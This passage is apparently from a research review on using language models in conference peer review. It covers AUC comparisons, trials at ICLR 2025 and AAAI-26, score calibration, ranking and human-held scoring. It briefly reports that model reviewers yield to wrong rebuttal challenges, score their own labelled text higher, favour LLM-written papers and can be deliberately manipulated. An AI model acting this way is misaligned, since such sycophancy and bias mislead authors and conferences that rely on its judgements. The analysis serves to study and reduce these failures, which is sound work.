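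A score that ranks the papers perfectly has an AUC of 1. AUC depends only on the order of the papers, so adding two points to every score would not change it.

The human average had an advantage in this comparison because it combined more reviews. If AI reviews were as common among papers that received a decision as among all submissions, these papers had about 1.4 AI reviews and 2.5 others each. Baumann and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on papers with at least two reviews of each kind:

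| Papers with | Number | Human average | AI average | All reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of each | 8,015 | 0.822 | 0.710 | 0.884 |
| At least two of each | 1,850 | 0.798 | 0.751 | 0.879 |

ICLR papers had 3.9 reviews on average, so most papers in the second row must have had exactly two of each kind. The gap shrinks from 11 points to 5 when the numbers are roughly equal, so more than half of the original gap seems to come from the number of reviews, although the two groups of papers may also differ in other ways.

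The remaining 5 points don't measure quality alone, because the area chair read these scores before deciding. If area chairs gave less weight to reviews that looked machine-written, the AI average would predict decisions less well even if its scores were just as good. The high AUC for all reviews together is also ambiguous, because AI reviews may add information about the paper or may help predict the decision only because they influenced it.

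### Trials at real conferences

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems because reviewers don't choose whether to get help. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports one from ICLR 2025, with 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers. Before reviewing began, the researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups in which none, half or all of the reviews would get feedback from a model.

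A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet privately sent reviewers comments on the text of selected reviews about an hour after submission. It flagged vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It had no access to the reviewers' scores and didn't suggest new criticisms. Reviewers could ignore the comments.

Of the reviewers who got feedback, 26.6% revised their review, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers compared the original and revised versions without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases. These cases came from reviews that had adopted most of the suggestions, so they show the feedback's effect under favorable conditions.

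The feedback had little effect on scores. During the review period, 8.1% of reviewers who got feedback changed at least one of their scores, compared with 7.5% of the control group, and the average change did not differ significantly. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others. Given the size of the groups, these rates are compatible with an effect on acceptance anywhere from a drop of 0.3 percentage points to a rise of 3.3. The trial shows that a model can improve the text of reviews without noticeably inflating scores. It is weaker evidence about models that judge papers, since this one only judged reviews.

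*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Review*, by Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), followed up by surveying and interviewing reviewers. Their accounts showed both tensions and benefits, and the researchers' design advice includes protecting reviewers' expertise, agency and responsibility.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence went further at its 2026 conference, AAAI-26. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote a labelled review of each of the 22,977 papers in full review, for less than a dollar each. The system examined the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages, then criticised and revised its own draft. It could run code and search the web.

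These reviews appeared alongside at least two human reviews and contained no score or recommendation. AAAI had already ruled out numerical ratings, automated decisions and replacing human reviewers.

The organisers then surveyed authors and committee members, who rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was for identifying technical errors. On the other three criteria, respondents found AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues, contain technical errors and make unhelpful suggestions. Among committee members, 46.6% said the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

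Biswas and colleagues report that 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. They don't report whether the changes favoured the authors, so these figures can't show whether there was a positivity bias. Some members may also have been influenced without noticing.

Participation was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. Of the 5,834 responses, 575 were from authors about AI reviews, and these cover at most 2.5% of the papers. Every paper got an AI review, so there is no control group for measuring an effect on acceptance.

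Two trials in 2026 could fill some of these gaps. For each paper, NeurIPS randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work without help, to use an LLM freely, or to use one with more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. If the organisers also compare the scores, they could estimate how much LLM assistance raises scores, which archive data can't establish.

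EMNLP 2026 keeps AI reviews out of the decision. According to Baumann and colleagues, authors see them only after the rebuttal period and then answer a survey. The aim, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026), is to compare the usefulness and factual accuracy of reviews written by AI tools. Authors know their papers well enough to spot factual errors, but they may rate a review more favorably if it praises their work. Neither trial seems to have published results by early October 2026.

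### Stricter instructions and calibration

The easiest way to reduce score inflation is to use a stricter prompt. As the earlier tests showed, this can lower the average score by a point or more, but it can also leave most papers with the same score, and it doesn't reliably protect against rewriting.

Calibration instead adjusts the scores afterwards, using papers that people have also scored. The usual method fits a straight line that predicts the human average $h$ from the model's score $m$:

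$$\hat h = \bar h + r\,\frac{s_h}{s_m}\,(m-\bar m),$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two, and $s_h$ and $s_m$ are their standard deviations. The line removes the average inflation. If the correlation is low, it also pulls every prediction toward the human mean, because the model's score contains little information.

Fichtl and colleagues didn't test calibration, but their published averages, spreads and correlations for 50 ICLR 2026 papers are enough to work out what it would do:

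| Reviewer | Correlation | A 6 becomes | An 8 becomes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 0.98 |
| Qwen | 0.13 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 1.24 |
| Human mean for every paper | | 4.3 | 4.3 | 1.25 |

Calibrated GPT-5 scores would be about a fifth more accurate than giving every paper the average score, while calibrated Qwen scores would be barely more accurate than giving the average. The errors would be larger on new papers, because the calibration lines were fitted to the same papers used to test them.

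Calibration corrects inflated scores well, but it can't make an uninformative score informative. A conference would also have to repeat it for every model, prompt and scale, since new model versions can be far harsher than old ones. It wouldn't remove gains from rewriting or from empty rebuttals, because it adjusts a score the same way whether or not the science improved. Because it uses human scores as the standard, it would also copy any bias that human reviewers share. Fine-tuning a model on human reviews, as in *OpenReviewer*, has the same limitation.

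### Ranking papers instead of scoring them

Another option is to ask the model which of two papers is better and build a ranking from many such choices. Comparing every pair of the 11,672 papers submitted to ICLR 2025 would take about 68 million comparisons, but comparing each paper with only 20 others would take about 117,000.

When papers are ranked, it doesn't matter if a model overrates them all equally or how it interprets a score of 8. Direct comparisons might also separate papers that the model would score the same, which would help against score compression, but only if the model can detect a difference in quality. Qwen's and Llama's scores hardly correlated with human scores, so sorting papers by those scores would produce an almost random order. Direct comparisons by these models might be better, but none of the studies discussed here tested this on full papers.

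Ranking papers doesn't correct a preference for style, since the models that compared abstracts in pairs still favoured the LLM-written ones. Rewriting a paper would also still raise its rank. GPT-5's scores in the ICLR sample had a standard deviation of about one point, so a gain of 0.45 points would move a paper from the middle of the ranking to about the 67th percentile. The advantage would disappear if every author rewrote their paper and gained equally, but if only some did, the other authors' papers would drop in the ranking.

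### Judging rebuttals in a fresh context

To reduce sycophancy after a rebuttal, a conference could open a new session and give the model the paper, the review and the rebuttal as three documents, rather than adding the rebuttal to the conversation in which the model wrote its review. The model would then decide whether the authors had answered each criticism.

The best evidence for this remedy is Kim and Khashabi's experiment. Models accepted fewer wrong challenges when they saw both answers side by side than when one came as a user's reply. They also accepted fewer correct challenges, so most of the improvement came from greater resistance to all challenges.

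For a conference, that could mean fewer undeserved score increases but also more authors whose valid corrections are ignored. Nobody has reported how the change affects review scores. The new session should also omit who wrote the review, because models have given higher scores to text labelled as their own.

A fresh context affects only the response to rebuttals. If the model scores the paper again, the new score will be as inflated as any other first score. Asking the model only which criticisms remain, and leaving the score to a person, would avoid this.

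### Several models and errors they share

Human reviewers are also noisy and biased, and some collude. But Baumann and colleagues argue that averaging human reviews partly cancels out their errors, while different models make the same errors. Averaging helps less when reviewers' errors are more strongly correlated.

Let each reviewer's error have standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the errors of any two reviewers have correlation $\rho$. The average error of $n$ reviewers then has variance

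$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

Averaging more reviews reduces the error specific to each reviewer, but not the error reviewers share. If each review has a typical error of 1.5 points and the errors are independent, averaging four reviews reduces the typical error to 0.75 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4, it is still 1.1 points after four reviews, and adding more reviews can't reduce it below 0.95.

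In the sample of 60 papers, two human reviewers' scores correlated at 0.14, a model's and a human's at 0.15, and the two models' at 0.49. If the models agreed only because both tracked what human reviewers have in common, their scores would correlate at about 0.15²/0.14, or 0.16. By this rough estimate, two thirds of the models' agreement comes from something else. The share is larger if the 0.15 compares models with average human scores instead of individual ones.

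From the same three correlations, one can estimate how closely an average of several scores would track the human consensus, meaning the average of an unlimited number of human reviewers:

| Scores averaged | Human reviewers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.57 |

A single model does about as well as a single person here, but four people do better than any number of models. Adding one model to a panel of four human reviewers raises the correlation from 0.63 to 0.68, about as much as adding a fifth person. Adding three more models raises it only to 0.69. These figures don't reflect score inflation, so the scores would need calibrating before use. The correlations are also very uncertain because the sample has only 60 papers.

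The human consensus can be wrong, which weakens the argument somewhat. Some criticisms that only the models share may identify real faults that people miss, and human reviewers share biases that averaging doesn't remove, such as harshness toward competitors. Part of the models' agreement may also come from being given the same prompt, which a conference could vary.

AI reviews of the same paper also have more similar text than human reviews do. Baumann and colleagues measured this in much the same way as the similarity of rewritten papers, and found a similarity of 0.882 between two AI reviews and 0.811 between two human reviews. The gap was wider for the weaknesses and questions alone, with similarities of 0.835 and 0.658. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" for 21.7% of papers, while no common phrase in the human reviews reached 1%.

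The AI reviews in that experiment were written with the same prompt and format, which makes them look more alike. In the real ICLR 2026 reviews, where people presumably used many prompts and models, fully AI-generated reviews of different papers were only slightly more similar than other reviews (0.486 against 0.467).

Using several models makes a paper's score depend less on which model reviews it, a choice that made a difference of 1.2 points between the GPT and Claude reviewers. It also dilutes any preference a model has for text from its own family. But it doesn't remove inflation that most models share, and it offers little protection against rewriting, which raised scores with all three reviewers that Baumann and colleagues tested. It also wouldn't remove a general preference for LLM text, since GPT-4o and Gemini favoured papers by DeepSeek models too.

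### Leaving the score to people

The remaining remedy is to let a model comment on the paper but have a person choose the score. Several results are consistent with this approach working. Assisted reviews were much less inflated than fully generated ones, and their scores distinguished better between weak and strong papers. The ICLR 2025 trial improved the text of reviews without measurably changing average scores.

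The first result may exaggerate the benefit, though. Many reviewers classed as LLM-assisted may have chosen their score first, then used a chatbot only to write up their opinion. In that case, there was no inflated score to correct.

Having models list a paper's faults and people weigh them would also suit what models do well. GPT-5 found about as many faults as a human reviewer but lowered its scores too little for them, and respondents at AAAI-26 complained that the AI system used there had trouble telling major issues from minor ones.

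Teo and colleagues tested this kind of fault-finding by planting 1,164 contradictions in 257 published papers, with each contradiction at a known distance from the paper's main claims. Review systems more often missed the contradictions farther from those claims, which were less important.

A person can check a reported contradiction against the paper, which isn't possible with a score. But checking takes time, and Baumann and colleagues cite false-positive rates of up to 35% for current error-detection tools. Being able to find planted errors also doesn't protect a system from persuasion, and Teo and colleagues confirm that review systems can still be deliberately manipulated.

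When people assign the scores, the model's inflated, compressed and style-sensitive scores stay out of the record, but its text can still influence the reviewer. A reviewer who first reads two pages of praise may score the paper higher. Baumann and colleagues cite evidence from other fields that people's work shifts when they see a model's output, and warn that reviewers could adopt the models' errors.

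It also works only if reviewers form their own judgement, which conferences find hard to enforce. Fichtl and colleagues examined the rules of 63 AI conferences and 48 medical journals in May 2026. About half of the conferences allowed reviewers some use of AI, 21% banned it and 27% had no policy, while 58% of the journals banned it. ICML 2026 rejected 497 papers, about 2% of its submissions, after catching reviewers who had used an LLM despite agreeing not to.

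A conference could make human control more than a formality by having reviewers record a score before they see any AI text. Reviewers could still change the score afterwards, and the conference would know how often the model's comments moved a score and in which direction. The AAAI-26 survey couldn't show this because it covered only whether people's evaluations had changed.
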